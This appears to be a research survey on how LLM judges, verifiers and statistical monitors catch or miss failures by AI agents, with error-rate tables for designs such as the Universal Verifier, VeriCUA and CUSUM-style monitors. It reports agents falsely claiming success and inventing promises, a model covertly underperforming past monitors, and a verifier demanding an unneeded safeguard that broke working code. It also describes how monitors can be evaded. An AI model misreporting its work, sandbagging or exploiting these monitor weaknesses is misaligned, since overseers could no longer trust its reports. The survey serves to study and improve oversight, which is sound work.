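The zero arose because the gate, which gave the final verdict on each conversation, read neither the judge's scores nor its notes. The judge gave each conversation a pass or fail on three tests: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. Low scores went into the log, but the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check. A conversation in which the agent placed the wrong order could therefore fail all three of the judge's tests and still pass the gate.

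The categories also did not cover 15 of the 30 patterns that the analyst eventually confirmed. Those 15 included losing track of the cart, mishandling a confirmation and ignoring an allergy. When the judge did write about such a problem, it had no suitable category to record it under. It wrote 125 notes across 220 conversations.

| Subject of the note | Notes | Failed on brand voice | Failed by the gate |
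|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation and other safeguards | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

An earlier set of 381 conversations shows the same disconnection. The gate failed 121 of them, all because the agent had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note.

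Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its observations. The system certainly discarded them, because the software works that way. It is less certain that the judge often detected the defects, because nobody checked its notes one by one. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 80 conversations and together found defects in 16 of them (20%), with one reviewer finding defects in 15 and the other in 9. If that sample is typical, about two-thirds of the judge's notes would be false alarms even if it had caught every defect the reviewers found. The reviewers probably missed some defects, since most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had overlooked.

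The zero therefore measures the gate and is almost no evidence of how well the model reads a conversation. The percentages are also unlikely to hold elsewhere, because they come from one company's agent, a single analyst identified the 23 defects, and the program that generated the conversations was weighted towards difficult situations such as complicated diets and cancelled orders. Other companies could easily have the same problem of a judge's findings never reaching the part of the system that makes the decision.

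### Taking the agent's word for it

Judges often seem to accept the agent's own account of what it did. In one office task that Lù and colleagues examined, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another case, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column of a page, but the agent opened the second item in the first row. The agent described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

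Kim and colleagues read the 384 wrong approvals and found the same habit. Gemini 3 Flash in particular tended to repeat the executor's claim without checking it against the requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often approved the work without looking at the evidence.

Confident closing messages seem to account for only a small part of why judges miss false successes, although Advani argues that they are the main reason. When the last message was removed, four of the five judges did better, but the largest gain was 0.076 in AUROC, and none came close to being reliable. Three of the judges also rated failed runs with a confident ending as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than failed runs where the agent admitted the problem. This gap fits Advani's explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the removal test because a sensible judge would also treat an admission as good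 evidence of failure.

A model may also deliberately hide poor work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models.

### Mistaking activity for progress

A long list of actions can look like productive work. The clearest examples are the 86 loops Liu and colleagues found, in which agents made no progress but still received credit.

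Advani proposes the same explanation for the judges' results on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, but the evidence there is weak. The test compared 100 false successes with 100 runs in which the agent admitted failure. All 200 runs had failed, so the best AUROC of 0.54 doesn't measure whether judges can tell failure from success. Length also explains the results poorly. On the easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 calls and admitted failures averaged 37, so a judge that simply rewarded length would have favoured the admitted failures.

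LLM judges can miss repetition even when asked about it directly. Lù and colleagues asked their judges a separate question about whether the agent had got stuck in a loop. A judge based on GPT-4o mini missed between 41% and 83% of these loops, depending on what it saw of the final page. It missed the fewest when it didn't see the final page, perhaps because it then had to rely on the list of actions.

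### Errors spread over several turns

Some errors are visible only when the judge compares different parts of a run. In one of the ordering agent's test conversations, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation would look fine by itself, and a judge can detect the danger only by connecting the allergy with the items already in the cart.

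In another example, the customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the agent to confirm "my order". The judge must work out which earlier proposal the customer means and whether the agent still has the details right.

Zhang and colleagues argue that recall falls as an error spreads over more of the conversation. They rate the judge's detection as medium for a reply in the wrong language, low for an item that appears in the cart by mistake, and close to none for an agent that loses track of what the customer is confirming. These ratings are broad and not based on measured rates. They are also hard to reconcile with the judge's notes, because 114 of the 125 were about confirmations or carts, which should be the hardest problems to detect. Either the judge detects such errors better than the ratings suggest, or many of the notes are false alarms.

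The researchers propose an experiment, which they have not yet run, that would help settle this. They would add the missing categories, run the judge again on conversations that people have labelled, and measure how many more defects it reports. They expect the new categories to improve the labels but to recover few of the errors that span several turns, for which the judge would also need a record of how the cart and the order changed.

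### Evidence the judge never saw

In several of these studies, the judge lacked information it needed. Kim and colleagues' verifiers could not run the tests. Liu and colleagues gave their main judge only a summary of the agent's steps, but gave the full record to the model that reviewed the suspicious scores. For AppWorld, Advani's judges saw a list of calls without the responses, and in one version they didn't see the task either.

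These designs may make the judges look worse than the underlying models are. The designs are still relevant because operators often shorten the record in the same way to save money.

More evidence doesn't always improve a judge's verdicts, though. When Lù and colleagues gave the GPT-4o mini judge a screenshot of the final page, 64.5% of the runs it passed were real successes. Adding a text outline of the same page lowered this to 62.1%. Advani's judges also scored no higher than 0.65 when given the full task specification. A judge can also overlook evidence even when it has everything it needs. In one shopping task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, but the agent stopped after adding it to the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

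### Where judges raise false alarms instead

LLM judges can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the question, the material and the model. The Universal Verifier rejected successful runs far more often than it passed failed ones, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested almost never missed an error but flagged many correct recommendations as wrong.

Lù and colleagues also asked their judges about a rarer problem, whether the agent had done anything that could cause unwanted side effects, such as buying an item nobody requested. Given a text outline of the final page, the GPT-4o mini judge found 71% of these cases, but only about 7% of its flags were correct.

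Two of the three models that were lenient as verifiers in Kim and colleagues' teams were much stricter in a separate check. The researchers gave all three models the requirements and a summary of the work from 285 runs, and asked whether each run should pass. The fixed grader had passed 41 of the runs (14.4%). Gemini 3 Flash passed 53%, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 11% and GPT-5.4 Mini passed 10%. The reported rates of agreement with the grader imply that Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini each rejected about three-quarters of the 41 runs the grader had passed, and passed fewer than one in ten of the others. As verifiers, they had approved 60% and 36% of failing work, respectively. The two tests used different runs and evidence, so it isn't clear why these models were stricter in the separate check.

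The three models also agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance (kappa 0.07). When the researchers included the grader's verdict in the prompt, kappa rose to 0.74. The models had apparently copied the verdict, so agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy if they have all seen the same verdict.

A false alarm can also damage work that was going well. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, the executor had written a patch for the web framework Django that would have improved its score. The verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor's attempt to add it broke one of the original tests. Across 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, teams scored 5.5 points higher on average without a verifier.

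## The case for building a better judge

Many of the misses described so far have causes that a designer could remove. Some verifiers couldn't run the tests, some judges were given only a summary of the steps, and one company's gate didn't use what its judge had written. People who build judges cite these cases to argue that misses come mainly from poor design, and that better design can reduce them without adding as many false alarms. A lower miss rate alone doesn't prove this, since any judge can miss fewer errors by rejecting more runs.

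### What a newer model changes

Rosset and colleagues measured the trade-off on 140 web runs labelled by in-house experts. They replaced the language model in two older judges, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, with GPT-5.2, but kept each judge's prompts and method of selecting screenshots. They also tested their own Universal Verifier. The *d′* column, calculated from the published rates, measures how well a judge tells successful runs from failed ones, separately from how strict it is.

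| Judge | Model | Missed failures | False alarms | Kappa | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 0.8 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 2.8 |

With the newer model, WebVoyager's judge missed far fewer failures but rejected nearly twice as many successful runs. It also became better at telling failed runs from successful ones, so greater strictness explains only part of the change. WebJudge's misses fell by 15 points and its false alarms rose by 24, but its *d′* barely moved, so almost all of its change came from greater strictness.

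WebJudge had already shown this pattern with an earlier model. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced this judge, which lists the key requirements of a task before it selects screenshots and judges the run. On 300 tasks on live websites, switching from GPT-4o to o4-mini raised its average agreement with people from 83.6% to 85.7%. On the runs in AgentRewardBench, the same switch raised the share of passes that were correct from 73.7% to 82.0%, but the judge became "overly conservative". For one agent on everyday websites, people passed 55.1% of the runs, WebJudge with GPT-4o passed 52.6%, and WebJudge with o4-mini passed 33.3%. Even if all of o4-mini's passes were right, it rejected about 40% of the successful runs. On harder office tasks, people passed 18.4% and o4-mini passed 3.5%, so it rejected about 81% of the successful runs even if all its passes were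 right.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) explains why such comparisons can mislead. Each judge has its own curve of possible trade-offs, so comparing two judges at their default settings means comparing arbitrary points on different curves. A judge can have higher sensitivity at its default setting and still be worse than the other across the whole curve. The paper proposes getting a graded score from every judge and applying the same threshold rule to all of them. The web judges in the table gave only yes-or-no verdicts on the outcome, so *d′* is a rough substitute.

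### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier divides the work into steps, several of which target a particular kind of mistake:

1. A model writes a list of scoring criteria, called a rubric, from the task alone. It doesn't see the run.
2. A model scores the criteria using only the agent's text and actions.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones for each.
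4. A model extracts evidence from those screenshots, drops criteria that turn out not to apply, and corrects wrong assumptions in the rubric.
5. A model scores the criteria again with this evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts.
6. A separate check looks for side effects that nobody requested.
7. A final call gives the yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

Writing the rubric before scoring the run prevents misses. In an early version, a single call did both, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. A rubric that adds requirements to the request can cause false alarms. One task asked for a live music event and songs by its performers. An old rubric also required ticket information, an event link and links to the songs, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under a rubric limited to the request, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.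 Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's gain in kappa to better rubrics.

The screenshot steps are meant to catch small false claims in long runs. In one run, the agent reported that a model had improved an image-captioning score by 6.2%, although the page it had opened gave 2.8%. The side-effect check covers mistakes that a rubric can't anticipate. For example, an agent asked to compare shipping options for a car part added the part to the shopping cart.

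This takes many more model calls than using a single prompt. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, most of them in parallel.

### Separating the design from the model

Rosset and colleagues also ran the Universal Verifier with older models, which makes it possible to compare designs that use the same model.

| Model | Judge | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
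| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 45% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0% | 28% |

With each model, the Universal Verifier made fewer mistakes of both kinds, which a change in strictness alone could not achieve. The balance between the two still depends on the model. With GPT-5.1, the verifier missed 17% of failures and rejected 15% of successes, while with GPT-5 it missed 5% of failures and rejected 21% of successes.

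The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers tested the verifier on the same 140 runs they used to develop it, over three weeks and 32 experiments. The published rates also imply that only 59 of those runs failed. A judge that missed none of 59 failures could still have a true miss rate of 6%.

An automated experiment suggests that false alarms can be reduced further. A coding agent edited the expert's best version to raise kappa, and edits were kept only if they didn't increase misses. One of the kept edits told the verifier to judge whether a reasonable user would consider the output useful, which corrected more than ten false alarms over minor flaws. But small gains are hard to confirm, because kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 even with the same prompts.

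Chen and colleagues found an even simpler fix in their restaurant experiment: naming the restaurant in each review. Without the names, the stated reason for about 60% of false alarms was that the evidence couldn't be connected to an option. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and sharply reduced false alarms, and the models still caught almost every error. The models that had been most prone to false alarms still rejected some correct recommendations, especially when the account of the assistant's work was detailed.

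### Annotators who changed their verdicts

A second test of the Universal Verifier used 106 runs that its developers had not used to design it. Two annotators from an outside company, Browserbase, judged each run, and a third broke ties. The annotators first judged the run after seeing only the task, the run itself and the unscored rubric. They then read the verifier's verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed.

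The published results for this set are 8% missed failures, 31% false alarms and a kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs of the verifier. All three use the second round of labels. The next table compares the two rounds for the verdicts that the annotators saw, with the number of successes calculated from the published rates.

| Human labels | Runs labelled successful | Missed failures | False alarms | Kappa |
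|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the verifier's reasoning | 29 | 5% | 62% | 0.39 |
| After reading it | 17 | 4% | 35% | 0.63 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That was true in the second round, when kappa between the annotators was 0.53. In the first round, the annotators' kappa was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39.

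The annotators changed 34 individual outcome verdicts, about one in six. In 31 of these, they changed a success to a failure after the verifier had rejected the run.

Many of these changes probably corrected real oversights, because the verifier cited facts that the annotators could check. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche that met several conditions because the agent had applied the right filters, but the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the same results. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Even expert labels may contain such oversights. A Microsoft expert reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and rejected eight, although the expert and the annotators may have defined success differently.

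The annotators may also have anchored on the verdict, moving toward it because they had seen it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous labelling task. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who were more sceptical of AI corrected its labels more often. They also changed more labels that were already right, but they were still more accurate overall.

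The direction of the changes is only weak evidence for either explanation. The verifier was stricter than the annotators, so most disagreements were over runs it had rejected, and most changes would be from success to failure under either explanation. Disagreements over runs that the verifier passed and the annotators rejected are slightly more informative. Their number stayed at four, while disagreements over runs the verifier rejected fell from 18 to 6. Annotators who simply deferred to the verifier should have changed their labels in both kinds of disagreement. But four runs are very few, and pointing out a specific fault may be more persuasive than saying there is none.

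An experiment could settle this by showing some annotators a wrong verdict with plausible reasoning. Until then, the verifier's false-alarm rate on this set could be anywhere from about 35% (if every change was a correction) to 62% (if none was).

These labels are also poorly suited to comparing the verifier with other judges, because only the verifier could have influenced them. Even so, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 rejected 18% of successful runs, compared with 31% for the verifier, though it missed 28% of failures, compared with 8%. There were only 17 successful runs, so the difference in false alarms is about two runs.

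### Pairing each faulty run with a clean one

Mohammadi avoids human labels by creating the errors. A scripted agent first completes each case correctly on the simulated refund desk. A program then changes one step and replays the case, so every later tool response is genuine. The correct run is called the faulty run's clean parent.

The pairs make it possible to separate detection from a general tendency to flag. Paired discrimination is

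Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean parents flagged).

For example, one kind of fault adds an invented promise to the reply. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 25 of 50 such runs, an apparent recall of 50%. But it also flagged 17 of the 50 clean parents, so Δ is (25 − 17) / 50, or +0.16. A perfect judge scores +1, and one that ignores the fault scores 0.

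The next table compares this reply-only judge with one that read every step and was told to check each one. Both used Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: Δ | Step judge: recall | Step judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented item code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
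| Wrong refund amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped too early | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| All | | 61% | +0.16 | 86% | +0.83 |

The reply-only judge seemed to catch three-quarters of the wrong refunds, although nothing it read showed they were wrong. It also flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer case. Its recall for each hidden fault therefore depended on the kinds of request in which Mohammadi had placed it. After an update to the software that ran the model, its recall on the four hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ stayed at zero.

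The step judge caught every hidden fault without raising a false alarm. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model given the same steps and instructions, flagged nearly every run and had a Δ of −0.01. A good design therefore still needs a capable enough model, although only one prompt was tested and a different wording might have helped the smaller model.

The two Qwen judges received different inputs and had different tasks. Mohammadi separated these factors in a later experiment with 141 clean runs.

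| Judge sees | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Δ, hidden faults | Δ, faults that change the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

Showing the judge the agent's steps reduced both kinds of mistake. Telling it to check those steps then helped with the two faults that did the least visible damage, which were using the wrong tool and inventing an item code.

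### What the step judge still missed

The step judge had the evidence to catch every invented promise, because no tool response supported any of them. The program had added one of four such promises to each reply. The judge flagged the offer of a €10 voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged only one of the 42 runs that contained one of the other three. In one of those runs, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the run. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. In at least 11 of its 41 written explanations for such passes, the judge mentioned the invented promise and accepted it.

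A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool responses might catch these, but Mohammadi did not test one.

The step judge's precision in ordinary use is also uncertain. If 5% of runs are faulty, the later set of 141 clean runs raises the guaranteed precision from 55% to only about 63%. A 90% guarantee would require more than 700 clean runs without a false alarm.

Results were less favourable when a model controlled the agent and made its own mistakes. In 60 such runs, a fixed checker found 13 faulty ones, all of which had stopped too early.

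| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Other runs flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only | 11 of 13 | 18 of 47 | 1.3 |
| Step judge | 6 of 13 | 4 of 47 | 1.3 |

Here the step judge was more lenient but no better at telling faulty runs from sound ones. The seven faulty runs it passed all ended with an answer that read like a resolution, unlike the runs that were artificially stopped early. This test favours the reply-only judge because the only known fault in the test changes the reply. The fixed checker also can't detect wrong tools or invented promises, and the same model acted as agent and judge. Even so, the near-perfect results on inserted faults may not carry over to natural faults.

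### Letting the judge inspect the system and abstain

A record of the run may not show whether a file was saved or a setting changed. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that inspects the computer after the agent has finished. The judge first looks at which apps, folders and databases exist, then lists the task's requirements. It checks each requirement by viewing the screen, reading files or querying databases, but cannot change anything.

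Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. One lasting source, such as a saved file, is enough to confirm a requirement, but refuting a requirement takes two separate checks. The agent's own claim never confirms a requirement. If a necessary requirement remains unsettled and none has been refuted, the judge abstains.

Sun and colleagues compared this judge with a single prompt that includes the final screenshot and with a script that a model writes for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The table counts an abstention as a rejection, as the researchers did. The miss rates for AndroidWorld are calculated from precision and recall, because the published miss rates don't match them.

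| Tasks | Judge | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | Single prompt | 15% | 30% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 20% | 15% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7% | 12% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Single prompt | 28% | 25% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 26% | 22% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 14% | 29% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Single prompt | 25% | 40% |
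| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 22% | 28% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5% | 40% |

VeriCUA missed the fewest failures on all three sets, but on two of them this seems to have led to more false alarms than the script raised. Most of these false alarms were abstentions. The published rates imply roughly these totals for the three sets.

| Run | Passed | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful (233) | 167 | 7 | 59 |
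| Failed (371) | 38 | 250 | 83 |

When VeriCUA reached a verdict on a successful run, it was wrong about 4% of the time. It left 142 of the 604 runs undecided, about a quarter. If people settled those correctly, 45 errors would remain. Some of the 38 misses may be errors in the reference labels. Sun and colleagues estimate that the official OSWorld check wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 desktop runs that count as misses.

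Access to files and databases helped the judge pass more successful runs without missing more failures. On AndroidWorld, a version that could only see the screen reached a verdict on 45% of runs and did not pass 42% of the successful ones. With access to stored data, it reached a verdict on 82% of runs and did not pass 12% of the successful ones. Both versions missed 3 of 41 failures. In one run that the stored data settled, the user had asked for one video but the agent recorded three clips. The agent reported success and both rival judges agreed, but the extra files were in the phone's media store.

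The gain is smaller when the judge has only a recording of the run. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA was right on 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single prompt to the same model. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA raised accuracy from 57.0% to 70.4%, but it raised balanced accuracy, which gives failed and successful runs equal weight, only from 65.2% to 68.3%. Those figures are possible only if VeriCUA did worse than the single prompt on either the failed or the successful runs, so part of its gain on the hard runs came from a change in strictness. A single prompt to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all the runs and 69.7% of the hardest. VeriCUA used about 360,000 tokens per recorded run, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

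Letting a judge abstain can reduce its errors, but it leaves more cases for people to decide. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes judges of question answering that decide only when they can keep their error rate below a chosen limit. On one hard set of questions, with a limit of 20%, the best judge could decide only 53% of one model's answers. A stricter limit or a weaker judge leaves even more cases for people.

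### Evidence that the judge finds and then ignores

Giving a judge tools doesn't guarantee that its verdict will follow the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges had got right without it. On four of the five datasets, it was more effective at changing a verdict from success to failure than from failure to success.

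In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the run because of the note. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. They also changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

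The simplest precaution is to keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's instructions. Fixed rules like VeriCUA's might also help, since they determine the final verdict from the model's findings, but Sun and colleagues did not test these rules against misleading notes.

### Which uses these judges suit

Most designs that gave a judge evidence it had lacked, such as the agent's steps or the contents of a database, improved the trade-off between false alarms and missed errors. Newer models improved it less consistently and often made the judge stricter as well. The best-documented designs are still strict, so they suit some uses much better than others.

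The judge is best suited to selecting runs for training, because rejecting a success only wastes data, while accepting a failure trains the agent on a mistake. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a training system that keeps live web runs only if the Universal Verifier gives them a process score of at least 0.8. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs succeed. The table applies the outcome verdicts from the two Microsoft datasets to these runs.

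| Judge | Successes kept | Failures kept | Share of kept runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 304 | 270 | 47% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 224 | 60 | 21% |
| Universal Verifier, 140-run rates | 272 | 6 | 2% |
| Universal Verifier, 106-run rates | 276 | 48 | 15% |

Benchmark scores need more care because a judge's errors can distort them. If half of an agent's runs succeed, a judge with the Universal Verifier's error rates on the 140 runs would report a success rate of about 35%. The ranking of agents could also change if the judge wrongly rejects one agent's successes more often than another's.

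The Universal Verifier raises too many false alarms when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail, it would catch nearly all of the failures, but only about 14% of its flags would be right. A judge that can abstain works better here if people can review the runs it leaves undecided. On a narrow procedure like the refund desk, a step judge could produce far fewer false alarms, but its operator would first have to test it on several hundred sound runs and on faults the agent makes on its own.

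## The case for fixed checks and small statistical detectors

An operator can also avoid sending most runs to an LLM judge. The Universal Verifier needed 65 model calls to judge one typical run, which is hard to sustain for every run of a busy agent. Supporters of small detectors argue that programs that need little compute should check runs first, and that a language model should judge only the cases those programs can't settle. Dubey (2026) makes this case in the most detail in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, which tests a statistical monitor, a set of fixed checks and an LLM judge, and then uses the checks to repair failed runs.

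### A monitor that learns only from healthy runs

Dubey's monitor is trained only on healthy runs, so nobody has to collect and label failures. It measures how far each new step departs from those runs.

At every step, the monitor turns three kinds of data into numbers: the text of the step, the model's uncertainty about the words it chose, and details of the action, such as which tool the agent called and whether the call returned an error. A small network then predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Most of this network is random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output layer and takes 1.7 seconds. The surprise at a step is the size of the prediction error relative to the errors normal in healthy runs. Collecting and scoring the data takes under a millisecond per step.

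One surprising step may mean nothing. The monitor therefore keeps a running total, *S*, and updates it at each step:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + surprise − allowance).

The allowance is the amount of surprise a step can have without raising the total, *S*. Any excess adds to *S*, and a step with less surprise than the allowance lowers *S* towards zero. Suppose the allowance is 1 and the monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 4.

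| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spike: surprise | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One spike: *S* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady: surprise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steady: *S* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (alarm) |

The spike is larger than any step in the steady series, but its effect is gone by the third step. The rule thus filters out momentary oddities, such as a single slow page. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of monitoring to work by Page in 1954. Manufacturers use the same rule to catch small drifts in a process. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains that a chart based only on the current measurement can take longer to show these drifts.

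To set the threshold, the operator runs the monitor on healthy runs that it did not train on, records the highest *S* in each, and chooses a threshold at which only a set share of those runs, such as 5%, would raise a false alarm. Dubey keeps a separate total for each of the three kinds of data and compares the highest total with the threshold, because averaging them would dilute a change that affects only one.

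The rule measures how long an agent's behaviour stays unusual, which is not quite the same as how long an error lasts. If an agent refunds the wrong customer and then carries on normally, the total falls while the error remains. An agent that corrects a mistake by an unusual route may set off the alarm. A large enough spike, above 5 in this example, also raises an alarm at once. In the runs Dubey plots, the alarms came one step after the fault began, so accumulation can't have contributed much to them.

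### What the monitor caught

Dubey collected 2,823 runs from agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In most of the failed runs, a program inserted a fault at a known step. The table shows how much the detection rate varied across nine sets of runs.

| Inserted fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48% to 100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17% to 100% |
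| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66% to 86% on four of five sets |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor is much better at detecting strange behaviour than bad content. Dubey partly fixed this by adding nine measures of content, such as whether a search result resembles the query. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%, or to 45% in a version with a joint false-alarm budget.

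A shorter abstract listed for *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that the monitor detected 71% of failures in the 2,823 runs at a 5% false-alarm budget. The full paper shows that this figure came instead from a simulator that generated the monitor's input directly, with no agent involved.

The running total helps most when a failure has time to develop. Dubey compared the monitor with a detector that has no memory of earlier steps. The monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when a run continued for at least nine steps after the fault, but only 9 points higher when it continued for three or fewer. But in AFTraj-2K, a set of runs released with AgentForesight, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the error. The monitor ranked those runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught only 4.8% of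 the failures, about as many as random flags would.

### Moving the monitor to another model

A monitor trained on one agent can be useless on another. Dubey trained one on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks, tools and inserted faults. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy runs by the Llama agent raised the AUROC to 0.885.

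The monitor had learned what was normal for one model, and almost everything the second model did was unusual by that standard. Retraining is quick, but the operator needs new healthy runs every time the model, tools or settings change. If a provider updates a model without notice, the first sign may be a large number of false alarms.

### A judge that failed on different errors

Dubey at first assumed that an LLM judge would catch 90% of failures with a 2% false-alarm rate. Dubey then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts from labelled runs, and it caught 55% of failures (plus or minus about 10 points) with a 5% false-alarm rate.

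The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had absorbed corrupted content. The monitor caught all of the corrupted-content cases in the same runs. A judge evaluates meaning, so it easily detects a change of goal, but it can miss a garbled tool result that still looks like a normal one.

These figures don't show that the monitor is more accurate overall. In a separate comparison on other runs, it caught 54% of failures, about the same as the judge, but raised false alarms on 17% of sound runs. The argument for the monitor is that it costs almost nothing and misses different errors than the judge does.

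### Checks that recompute the answer

The fixed checks were far more accurate than either. The first uses the tool results the agent received to recompute any total it states. The second, the coverage check, confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Neither check has a threshold or needs training or access to the correct answer.

| Runs | Caught by totals check | Caught with coverage check | False alarms |
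|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| First set, more random output | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| Later set, checks unchanged | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on the later tasks | | 110 of 110 | 0 of 10 |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the first set, so the later set is the fairer test. The drop from 96% to 93% is small. But 64 sound runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 5.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs failed, only about 47% of the flags would be right.

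Much of the result depends on the coverage check, which requires someone to know in advance which calls a task needs. This is easy for a fixed procedure but harder when an agent can reach the answer in more than one way, as in the tasks Kaynar and colleagues used. In those tasks, a list of required calls could flag a sound run because it took a different route from the one listed.

A third check compares each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts its false-alarm rate below about 0.2% on similar runs. It found only 46% of the corrupted content, but nearly always within one step.

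### Repairing the flagged runs

A reliable flag is useful only if someone can act on it. Dubey took 55 failed runs that the checks had flagged, returned each to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue. Some runs succeed on a second attempt by luck, so a control group received no new information.

| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (control) | 16% |
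| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The finding, including the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check therefore recovered 29 points more than a plain second attempt. It was the only method whose advantage remained clear after Dubey corrected for testing five methods. Overall, it raised task success from 52% to 73% with about one extra model call per run, and it broke no correct runs because the checks had flagged none of them.

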